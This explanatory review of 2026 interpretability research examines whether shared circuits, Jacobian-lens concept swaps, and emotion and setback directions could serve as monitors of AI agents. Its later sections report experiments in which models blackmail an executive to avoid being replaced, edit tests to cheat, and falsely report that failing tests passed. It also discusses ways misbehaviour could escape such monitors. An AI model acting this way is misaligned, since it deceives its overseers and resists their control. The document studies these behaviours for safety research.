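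Every circuit also included all of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token's activation separately. Connections between MLP blocks made up most of what all the circuits had in common. Removing this backbone from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The circuits for language form scored somewhat higher on cross-task faithfulness when tested on one another's tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks. They grouped together on this measure but not on overlap. The differences were small, with median scores of 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups and 0.01 and 0.05 between them.

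The size of the parts also affects the answer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models, first counting whole attention heads and MLP blocks and then counting individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. These are the results from one of their two methods for finding circuits:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average overlap between two tasks' circuits | 0.56 | Near zero for most pairs |
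| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 percentage points | 29.4 percentage points |
| Median share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |

At the coarser level, removing an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. A large overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore poor evidence that the tasks use the same procedure, since both may need parts that the model needs for everything. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but few recurred from one example to the next. In the one model where the researchers tried them, concepts from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons.

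This weakens any argument based on overlap alone. It weakens Merullo's conclusion less than most, because that study counted attention heads but not MLP blocks, found little overlap with the year task, and correctly predicted how the mover heads would respond to the repair.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five models the same sums in digits and in words, and found similar circuits for both. The circuit changed when the models had to spell out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" instead of calculating it, so the operation mattered more than how the input was written. If the same is true of fakery, a coding agent might use different circuits to read forged entries and to write them, even if the concept "fake" is active in both cases.

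Tasks that sound alike may share little machinery. Kisako and colleagues also asked the models to find the structure of short sentences and of arithmetic expressions, and the circuit for each task could not do the other. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that feed a truthfulness probe and a reasoning probe, and found that the two shared fewer than about 40 features per prompt at any layer. By the final layers, about 460 features fed only the reasoning probe and about 250 fed only the truthfulness probe.

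### The same problem in another form or language

If two versions of a problem need the same steps, a model that uses the same circuit for both should do better on the unfamiliar version. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, and identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most in each format.

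| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is about 14 times chance. Models with more overlap in English were also more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish, and for Italian it was too weak to rule out chance. The low overlap in Spanish and Italian may partly reflect the models' frequent failures, so these figures don't show how much a model shares between two languages it handles well.

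Within each format, when a model made little use of its digit circuit on a sum, it nearly always got the sum wrong. When it made heavy use of the circuit, it was more likely to be right, but far from certain to be. Monitoring for misbehaviour might show the same asymmetry. If a model needs a component for some kind of misbehaviour but also uses it in harmless work, finding the component inactive would be good evidence that the misbehaviour isn't happening, while finding it active would be much weaker evidence that it is.

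Two other studies found a small shared core and other parts that depend on the format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, computer code and word problems, and found the greatest overlap among the highest-ranked neurons. Lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how many times two letters appeared in prompts to Pythia-410M, a small research model, and looked for the attention heads through which the counts affected its answer. They then gave the model reports in ordinary English and asked which of two claims had more support. Removing eight heads chosen using only the letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers. But heads chosen for one ordering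 of the letters did not always account for the effect in another. On a scale where 1 means the heads fully account for the effect and a negative score means that swapping in their outputs was worse than doing nothing, the scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84.

### Reuse and polysemanticity

Two tasks can also use the same neuron without sharing a step of computation if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. A well-known example in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, much of the apparent reuse would be an accident of how the network stores information.

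Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the best-known evidence for this kind of mixing, and that much of what looked arbitrary was a neuron extending from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the neuron's responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it had two unrelated jobs.

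In preliminary checks of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures are a rough indication at best because, as Cammarata acknowledges, they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what is considered one job.

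If Cammarata is right, Li and Subramani may have found low recurrence among neurons because neurons have narrow meanings. The neurons involved would then change with the subject of each example, even when the model follows the same procedure. Narrow meanings would also make it easier to name what a monitor detects, though the model would still reuse machinery across tasks.

### Circuits and dictionaries are not unique

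The circuit found for a task depends on the method used to find it. When Li and Subramani applied two standard methods to the same task, the resulting circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23. One of those methods gave a higher overlap, 0.56, between the circuits for two different tasks.

The measured overlap also depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of one task that differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject, and found average edge overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. An overlap of 0.27 between two different tasks is therefore more substantial than it seems, because even circuits for the same task often have an overlap well below 1.

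The dictionary of concepts that a sparse autoencoder learns from a model can depend on the autoencoder's size. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, and about a third of the concepts in the larger one were missing from the smaller one. Lin and Liu (2026) cite this result in *Position* as evidence against the assumption that a dictionary recovers the model's own concepts. Two tasks might therefore appear to share a concept in one dictionary but use two narrower concepts in another.

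Lin and Liu want researchers to state their assumptions whenever they make causal claims. For example, someone who patches a few attention heads assumes that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that was previously inactive. None of the ten papers they examined had a section setting out its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second check covered 30 papers but relied on abstracts and basic details such as titles, so it can't establish what the full papers disclosed. The request is still reasonable, because the problem with the indirect-object circuit arose when the test itself changed how the circuit worked.

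### The same heads in honest and dishonest answers

Most of these tasks have little to do with deception. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied some that do, including judging whether a statement is true and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed between users' correct and mistaken beliefs. In a model with N heads, the top √N heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40–87%, while two random sets of that size would share about one head. In Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the rankings shared 57 of their top 72 heads.

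Some of this overlap is the general reuse that appears between almost any two tasks. Tasks about sentiment or topic, which don't involve judging truth, shared four to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that do.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, silencing the shared heads raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user and that its knowledge is stored elsewhere. Silencing them had no such clear effect at 70 billion parameters, perhaps because other components can take over.

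Pandey also told seven of the models to state falsehoods. Between a quarter and three quarters of the most important heads were the same as for sycophancy. In the two models where Pandey traced connections between heads, the effects of those connections correlated at 0.97 or more across sycophancy, judging false statements and lying on instruction. A model may agree with a user because training rewarded it for pleasing people, and lie on instruction because it follows instructions. The connections had nearly the same effects in both cases, so their activity indicates that the model has registered a statement as wrong but doesn't explain why the model repeats it.

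When the models agreed with users about contested opinions, which have no correct answer, they used many of the same heads as when they agreed with falsehoods, but the heads' output pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction. A monitor that measured this direction could distinguish the two kinds of agreement, even if one that recorded only which heads were active could not.

The effect of a shared signal also depends on how later parts of the model use it. GPT-2 Medium uses many of the same attention heads to detect a repeated word in both of Merullo's tasks, but it avoids the repeated name in one and looks up the repeated object's colour in the other. A monitor of the coding agent would likewise have to check whether the active "fake" concept leads to a warning in the agent's report or to invented test results. Even if it led to invented results, that would not show why the agent invented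 them.

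## Swapping one concept and watching many behaviours change

Comparing circuits can show that two tasks use the same attention heads, but not that they use the same information. Swapping one concept for another can show that they do. If one swap changes the answers to several different questions, and each new answer fits the new concept, the questions probably draw on the same representation. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic swapped many concepts in Claude models for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Some swaps confirmed that a single concept serves many tasks. Others did not change the model's behaviour, even though the concept was clearly active, and these matter more for anyone trying to infer a model's goals from its concepts.

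### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of numbers, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. This works well near the end of the model but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier layers, which may use different directions for the same words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates the earlier activation into the final layer's terms before applying the matrix.

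To build the translation, researchers measure what a tiny change to an activation does later on. A change at layer ℓ and token t alters the final-layer activation at that token and at the tokens after it. The Jacobian is a matrix that records these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the earlier and later activations. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand short passages of text:

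J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h is an activation, and E is the average over passages, over the tokens t in each passage, and over every token t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, they calculate:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before its own predictions, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers rank the tokens by probability and look at the top few.

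The averaging matters because a concept's effect varies from passage to passage. In a question about legs, a little more "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". In a nursery rhyme, it might make "water" more likely. Over many passages these particular effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the general effect of making the word "spider" more likely at some point. The J-lens therefore picks out concepts the model is in a position to mention, whether or not it is about to. But the averaging also discards how the model is using the concept in a given passage, which is the information that would help most in inferring a goal.

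A third tool, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's output from its earlier activations, and it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. On one question where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the J-lens showed "Mars" and then "red". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains that a trained predictor picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including things the model has yet to work out. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further computation.

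Each token has its own direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors one could build any activation at all. The J-space contains only what a few of them can build:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder

Each v is a J-lens vector, no a is negative, and k is usually 25 or less. The sum without the remainder is the activation's J-space part. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what a model represents lies outside it. The lens also reveals little in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token.

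### From eight legs to six

The swap of "spider" for "ant", which changed the model's answer about the web-spinning animal's legs from 8 to 6, takes four steps.

1. The researchers find the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors that together come closest to matching the activation. Suppose these are 5 and 1.
2. They exchange the two amounts, which means subtracting four units of "spider" and adding four units of "ant".
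3. They leave everything perpendicular to the two vectors as it was.
4. They do this at every token and across a range of layers, then let the model finish its prediction.

The new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where V holds the two vectors, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts.

The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. Nanda also considers whether a model might combine a general representation of Frenchness with "capital city" to get Paris, without identifying France as a separate step. The difference in timing is evidence against this too. In some prompts that Nanda's team tried on another model, though,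 swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so in those cases the swap may be changing the answer directly.

An arithmetic problem gives clearer evidence that the model uses the swapped concept in a particular role. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first computes 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer moved towards 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it moved towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answers differed because the model had different steps left to carry out after each swap.

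On 50 two-step questions with a randomly chosen replacement, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Many swaps failed even though the questions were designed to have a hidden step with a one-word name.

Swaps also worked on plans and choices. Given a line of verse ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to rhyme it with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". After a swap to "light", it wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was influencing the line before the model wrote that ending. In another test, the model read a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It was asked to consider repeating or switching. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, only the concept for the one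 that suited the outcome was strongly active, and exchanging the two concepts reversed the model's choice. A concept's activity can therefore sometimes show which option a model has settled on, rather than merely read about. A monitor would need to make the same distinction to tell whether a coding agent has chosen to fabricate results or is only considering it.

### One country, several questions

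The most direct test of reuse replaced the model's internal concept of "France" with "China", using the same edit for each of several questions. The model's answers changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic reports that the currency also changed to the yuan, and points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each question.

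The researchers repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions per category and 192 swaps in all. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Months fell in between, and animal swaps rarely worked.

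The strength of the original concept before a swap was a good predictor of whether the swap would succeed. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the vectors for single number words. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the tasks share no concept. After most failures the model still gave the original answer, though the new one had often moved up the ranking.

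For countries, at least, this is better evidence of reuse than any overlap between circuits, because several tasks respond correctly to the same change. Reuse also makes the model harder to monitor, because someone who saw only that "France" was active could not tell whether the model was about to name a capital or a currency.

### The part of an activation that drives the answer

Directions other than a concept's J-lens vector can also represent it. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a different probe for the hidden concept by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this probe into a J-space part and a remainder, and tried swapping each. The J-space part typically made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

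| What the researchers swapped | Questions where the answer followed |
| --- | --- |
| The concept's J-lens vector | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder mostly influences the answer indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. Results were similar when the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

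A developer can't tell from accuracy alone which of these parts a probe depends on. A probe for deception might get most of its signal from the larger part, which has little direct effect on this kind of reasoning.

### Active but unused, used but unseen

In the most important experiment for monitoring, the model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, or checking whether the passage switched languages partway through. All four tasks require some knowledge that the text is in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in each.

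Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside a model given a Spanish passage. When asked, the model said the language was French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the pre-euro currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Over eight passages, the language and author it named followed the swap almost every time, while its ability to continue the passage and notice the interruption hardly changed.

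The researchers made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model might still use "Spanish" at other tokens when it continues a passage. But they made the same edit in all four tasks, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. Knowing how often the concept was active would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

A second experiment found the opposite problem. To break lines of text at a consistent width, Claude must keep track of how many characters it has written. In one passage, no numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more tokens, although the model never wrote one,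 and the swap changed the answer from F to S. Results were similar over eleven passages.

| Task | Is the concept active in the lens? | Does a swap change the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Detect a switch of language | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Break lines at the right width | No | No |
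| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the length | Yes | Yes |

The lens had no count to replace, so it is unsurprising that the swap failed to move the line break. The model broke the lines correctly, which is the evidence that it used a count, so it must have represented the count somewhere the lens doesn't capture.

A concept can be active in the J-space without affecting what the model does, which could cause false alarms. For example, a coding agent reading about a pretend bank might have "fake" active throughout a repair that doesn't depend on that concept. A model can also use a concept that doesn't show up in the J-space, which could let misbehaviour go undetected, as Gurnee and colleagues warn. If training rewards a bad behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become as automatic as breaking lines of text and no longer appear in the J-space.

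The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to write, and tested the model on fourteen kinds of task. At the heaviest setting, two-step questions became nearly impossible, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. The lens therefore complements reading a model's written reasoning, because it reveals most when the model works something out without writing it down. But the researchers have no general way to predict which tasks will use the J-space, so a developer can't assume that a new kind of misbehaviour will use it.

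### Concepts that are mentioned, imagined or avoided

A concept can also become active just because somebody mentioned it. The researchers had models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that named a concept, such as citrus fruits. Naming the concept made it appear in the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept had almost the same effect as just naming it, though saying it was irrelevant made it appear less. A monitor that searches for "sabotage" could therefore react to an instruction that forbids sabotage.

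Combining the lens with a probe might help with some of these cases. In one test, the model was asked to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, built to ignore the J-space, barely responded. With a sentence in the past tense, the probe for tense responded strongly, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A disagreement between the two tools may show that the model is imagining something or following an instruction, rather than just recognising what is in the text.

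Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache proposed a test from psychology that compares giving an obvious response with deliberately avoiding it. Gurnee's team adapted it using sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one.

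The researchers then used 63 sentences that each implied a concept, and removed that concept's J-lens vector at different depths. In the earlier layers of the J-space's range, removing the vector hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked, but made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake when told to avoid it. In the later layers, removing the vector made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The same concept therefore helps the model avoid a word at one depth and say it at another. Likewise, the concept "fake" could be active in an agent because the agent is avoiding a fabrication.

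### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two words that a reader has to connect. The researchers also tried an extension called the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, it averages the model's activations just before the model would write that word. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The J-lens became much less accurate as the hidden word got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it works only for words chosen in advance.

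The J-lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". In their commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The J-lens has no separate vectors for these. The lens might therefore show "fake" both when a model is faking a result and when it finds a faked one, even if the model clearly distinguishes the two.

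The words in a lens readout are also not separate pieces of evidence. After a model had read only the word "shark", its readout already included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few words, including those it hadn't reached. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared at a time. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the 25 or so active vectors may reflect different facets of a single state rather than 25 independent contents. A readout of "fraud", "fake" and "trick" may likewise come from one theme.

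### Outside assessments and replications

Nanda found the case for hidden intermediate steps convincing, but regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely report others. These errors probably do more damage when swapping a concept than when reading one, because the swap removes only part of the intended concept and also changes other things. Suppressing a concept might also affect only whether the model writes a particular word, and in a long response the missing word then affects everything the model writes afterwards. The "spider" and "France" experiments largely avoid this problem because they measure the model's next prediction.

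Gurnee's team found that later parts of the model respond far more strongly to J-lens vectors than to random directions, and took this as a sign that the J-space distributes information widely. Butlin and colleagues also question this evidence. The method selects directions for their effects on later output, so it was likely to find influential ones. These concepts might also reach the rest of the model through many separate mechanisms and have little else in common. The swaps are less open to this objection, because finding directions that make the model say "France" doesn't guarantee that replacing one of them will produce the right capital, language and continent for China.

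Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated several of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from only 25 passages. Many Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, and they found that a few meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a song. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. This new finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a lens can sometimes show what a model is doing as well as which concepts it is using. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* online demonstration lets visitors look for the hidden "spider" step in a Qwen model that answers the question about legs without writing any reasoning.

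*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that, in two models much smaller than Claude, the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and that more data didn't help. How the lenses compare depends on what is measured. In Anthropic's own tests, the J-lens was the best of three lenses at finding hidden steps and the worst at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee's team worked mainly with large models and doesn't know whether small ones have a comparable J-space. The GPT-2 result doesn't undermine the swaps on Claude, but a developer should check that the lens finds known hidden steps in a new model before relying on it as a monitor.

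Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a suspicious action than for confirming them. Gurnee's team also applied it to role-play, models with planted goals and audits of Claude. An unexpected word in the lens's output could give investigators an idea they would otherwise have missed, but they would still need an experiment to find out whether the model had acted on the concept behind that word.

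## Whose state an active concept describes: the model's, the user's or a character's

A concept can affect what a model does even when it describes someone else's state. If "desperate" is active in the coding agent, the desperate one might be a customer whose complaint the agent is reading, a character in sample text it is writing, or the agent itself. "The agent itself" is also ambiguous, because developers train a language model to play one particular character, a helpful AI that researchers usually call the Assistant, but the model can play other characters on request. A monitor therefore has to work out whether an active concept describes the Assistant, the user or someone else in the text.

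### Emotions that anyone in the text can have

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions to get one direction per emotion.

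These directions came from text about fictional characters, but they were also active for users and the Assistant. When a user wrote excitedly to the Assistant, "happy" was active on both the message and the reply, while "calm" was active only on the reply. In another test, a user cheerfully reported that Tylenol had taken all their pain away. "Terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, than when it was 1,000 mg. The user wasn't frightened, so the concept reflected the model's assessment of the situation.

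To test whether the model represents each speaker's emotions separately, the researchers generated conversations in which a person and an AI had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the Assistant. The directions stayed almost the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", or presented the conversation as a story the Assistant was telling.

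A monitor could combine these directions with a record of whose turn it is. If the speaker's version of "desperate" is active during the coding agent's turn, the complaining customer is a less likely source. But if the agent is writing dialogue, the speaker may be one of its characters. In transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's training, most of the strongest emotional activity came from text meant to sound emotional, such as role-play, or from material the model was reading.

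The researchers also looked for a record of one character's emotion that would stay active when the conversation turned to something else. A probe trained to find it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out cases, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. However, the ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found such a record. The model may instead draw on earlier text whenever someone's emotion is relevant. If so, a monitor's failure to detect desperation at one token doesn't show that the Assistant's earlier desperation no longer affects its behavior.

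### Desperation and blackmail

Although the emotion concepts are not specific to the Assistant, they can change what it does. In one test, the Assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to restrict or replace it, and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. In one transcript, activation of the "desperate" concept rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair private, where the concept described the executive. It was high again when the Assistant decided to threaten him, and there it described the Assistant.

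Without steering, the Assistant blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials in one version of the test. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the typical length of an activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect, lowering the rate to zero when added and raising it to 66% when subtracted.

The researchers also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they moved from subtracting the "desperate" concept to adding it, at up to 10% of an activation's length. In one example with added desperation, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded emotional, so someone reading its reasoning would have had no hint of the state behind it.

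Desperation doesn't specify an outcome, so it is not a goal. In these experiments it made the Assistant more willing to use drastic means to reach an outcome the situation already offered, such as avoiding replacement or passing the tests. Other emotions also changed the means it chose. Strong anger, for example, led the Assistant to expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage.

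In the steered transcripts, the Assistant reasoned about its own survival. This suggests that steering didn't work by making the executive seem more desperate and so easier to threaten, although the same concept can describe him. The experiment therefore connects the concept to the Assistant's conduct. It can't distinguish the model from the Assistant, because the model acts in these tests only by writing what the Assistant does.

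### A task that is going badly

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) studied a related state. The researchers built a direction from 1,774 stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. As a check, the researchers told each model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The direction became more active as the number of failures rose, up to about ten, but not as the number of seconds did.

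They then gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests after being told not to. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the direction's share of the activation's length rose from 3.8% to 6.1%. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs where the model didn't cheat. The share had dropped to 0.8% by the end of runs with cheating, but was still 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing without cheating.

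The size of the rise separated runs with cheating from runs without it with an AUROC of 0.77. The level was much less informative, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. Even if every run with cheating reached that level, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.73, or about 1.4.

Steering changed how often the models cheated, though not always in both directions. The strength of steering differs between the rows of this table.

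| Model and task | Cheating with the direction subtracted | Cheating without steering | Cheating with the direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, first contradictory test | 39% | 97% | – |
| Qwen, second contradictory test | – | 41% | 87% |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, solvable problems with a forbidden shortcut | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| Google's Gemma-4-31B, contradictory test | 20% | 42% | 56% |

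With moderate steering, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but the steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes before it cheated. The state therefore seems to affect the model's persistence more than its understanding of the task or what it is trying to achieve. When the researchers subtracted twice as much, the cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have mistaken this for an improvement.

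The steering that worked on Qwen was about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so the state probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without steering. In GPT-OSS, the direction was as active when the model failed honestly as when it cheated. In Gemma, steering made no difference on a second task, where the model didn't seem to treat copying a competitor's work as forbidden. The direction also comes from stories about other people's tasks, so it could be active when an agent reads about somebody else's failed repair.

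### Knowing what the user wants

Models can represent somebody else's goals as well as their emotions and setbacks. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied messages from people who share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some want the achievement recognised and others want criticism. The final message was identical in both cases, and only an earlier sentence showed which the person wanted.

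A probe identified the person's intent with 100% accuracy in six models from four families, even when the earlier sentence used wording absent from the probe's training data. A classifier that counted words did no better than guessing on the same test. When the person never stated a preference but the context implied one, for example because the object was a birthday present, the probe was still 87–95% accurate.

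Three of the six models nevertheless often failed to act on the user intent they had represented. When people wanted recognition, these models gave it without unsolicited feedback only 57–65% of the time, compared with 82–93% for the other three. When Kwon steered the three weaker models towards recognition, their rates rose to 85–98%. In these three models, a perfect reading of the user's intent was a poor guide to what the model would do. This gap between representation and behaviour didn't appear in the two largest models tested, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters.

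In Qwen2.5-3B, the average difference between the two kinds of message, taken at the layer where the probe worked best, did not steer the model properly. To change the replies, Kwon needed a later layer and a different way of calculating the direction, but didn't test which change mattered. As with the probes for hidden concepts, a probe's accuracy alone didn't show which direction affects the model's replies.

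When a probe for "wants fabricated results" fires in the coding agent, it might correctly describe the shop owner who typed the request. Even an agent that is about to refuse has to represent the owner's wish to identify what to refuse.

### Told not to think about aquariums

The J-lens experiments showed that forbidding a concept can activate it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result using a different way of measuring concepts. Lindsey had Claude Opus 4.1 copy an unrelated sentence, with instructions either to think about aquariums or not to think about them, and measured how closely its activations matched the "aquariums" direction as it wrote. The match was strong at some tokens when the model was told to think about aquariums. When it was told not to, the match was weaker but still slightly above the level for unrelated words.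 Most of the other Claude models behaved similarly.

The difference between the two instructions shows that the model has some control over the concept. This difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt only contained a remark such as "I don't often think about aquariums". But a monitor with a low threshold would raise an alarm under both instructions, and a higher threshold would be hard to choose because the concept's strength varied widely between words and sentences.

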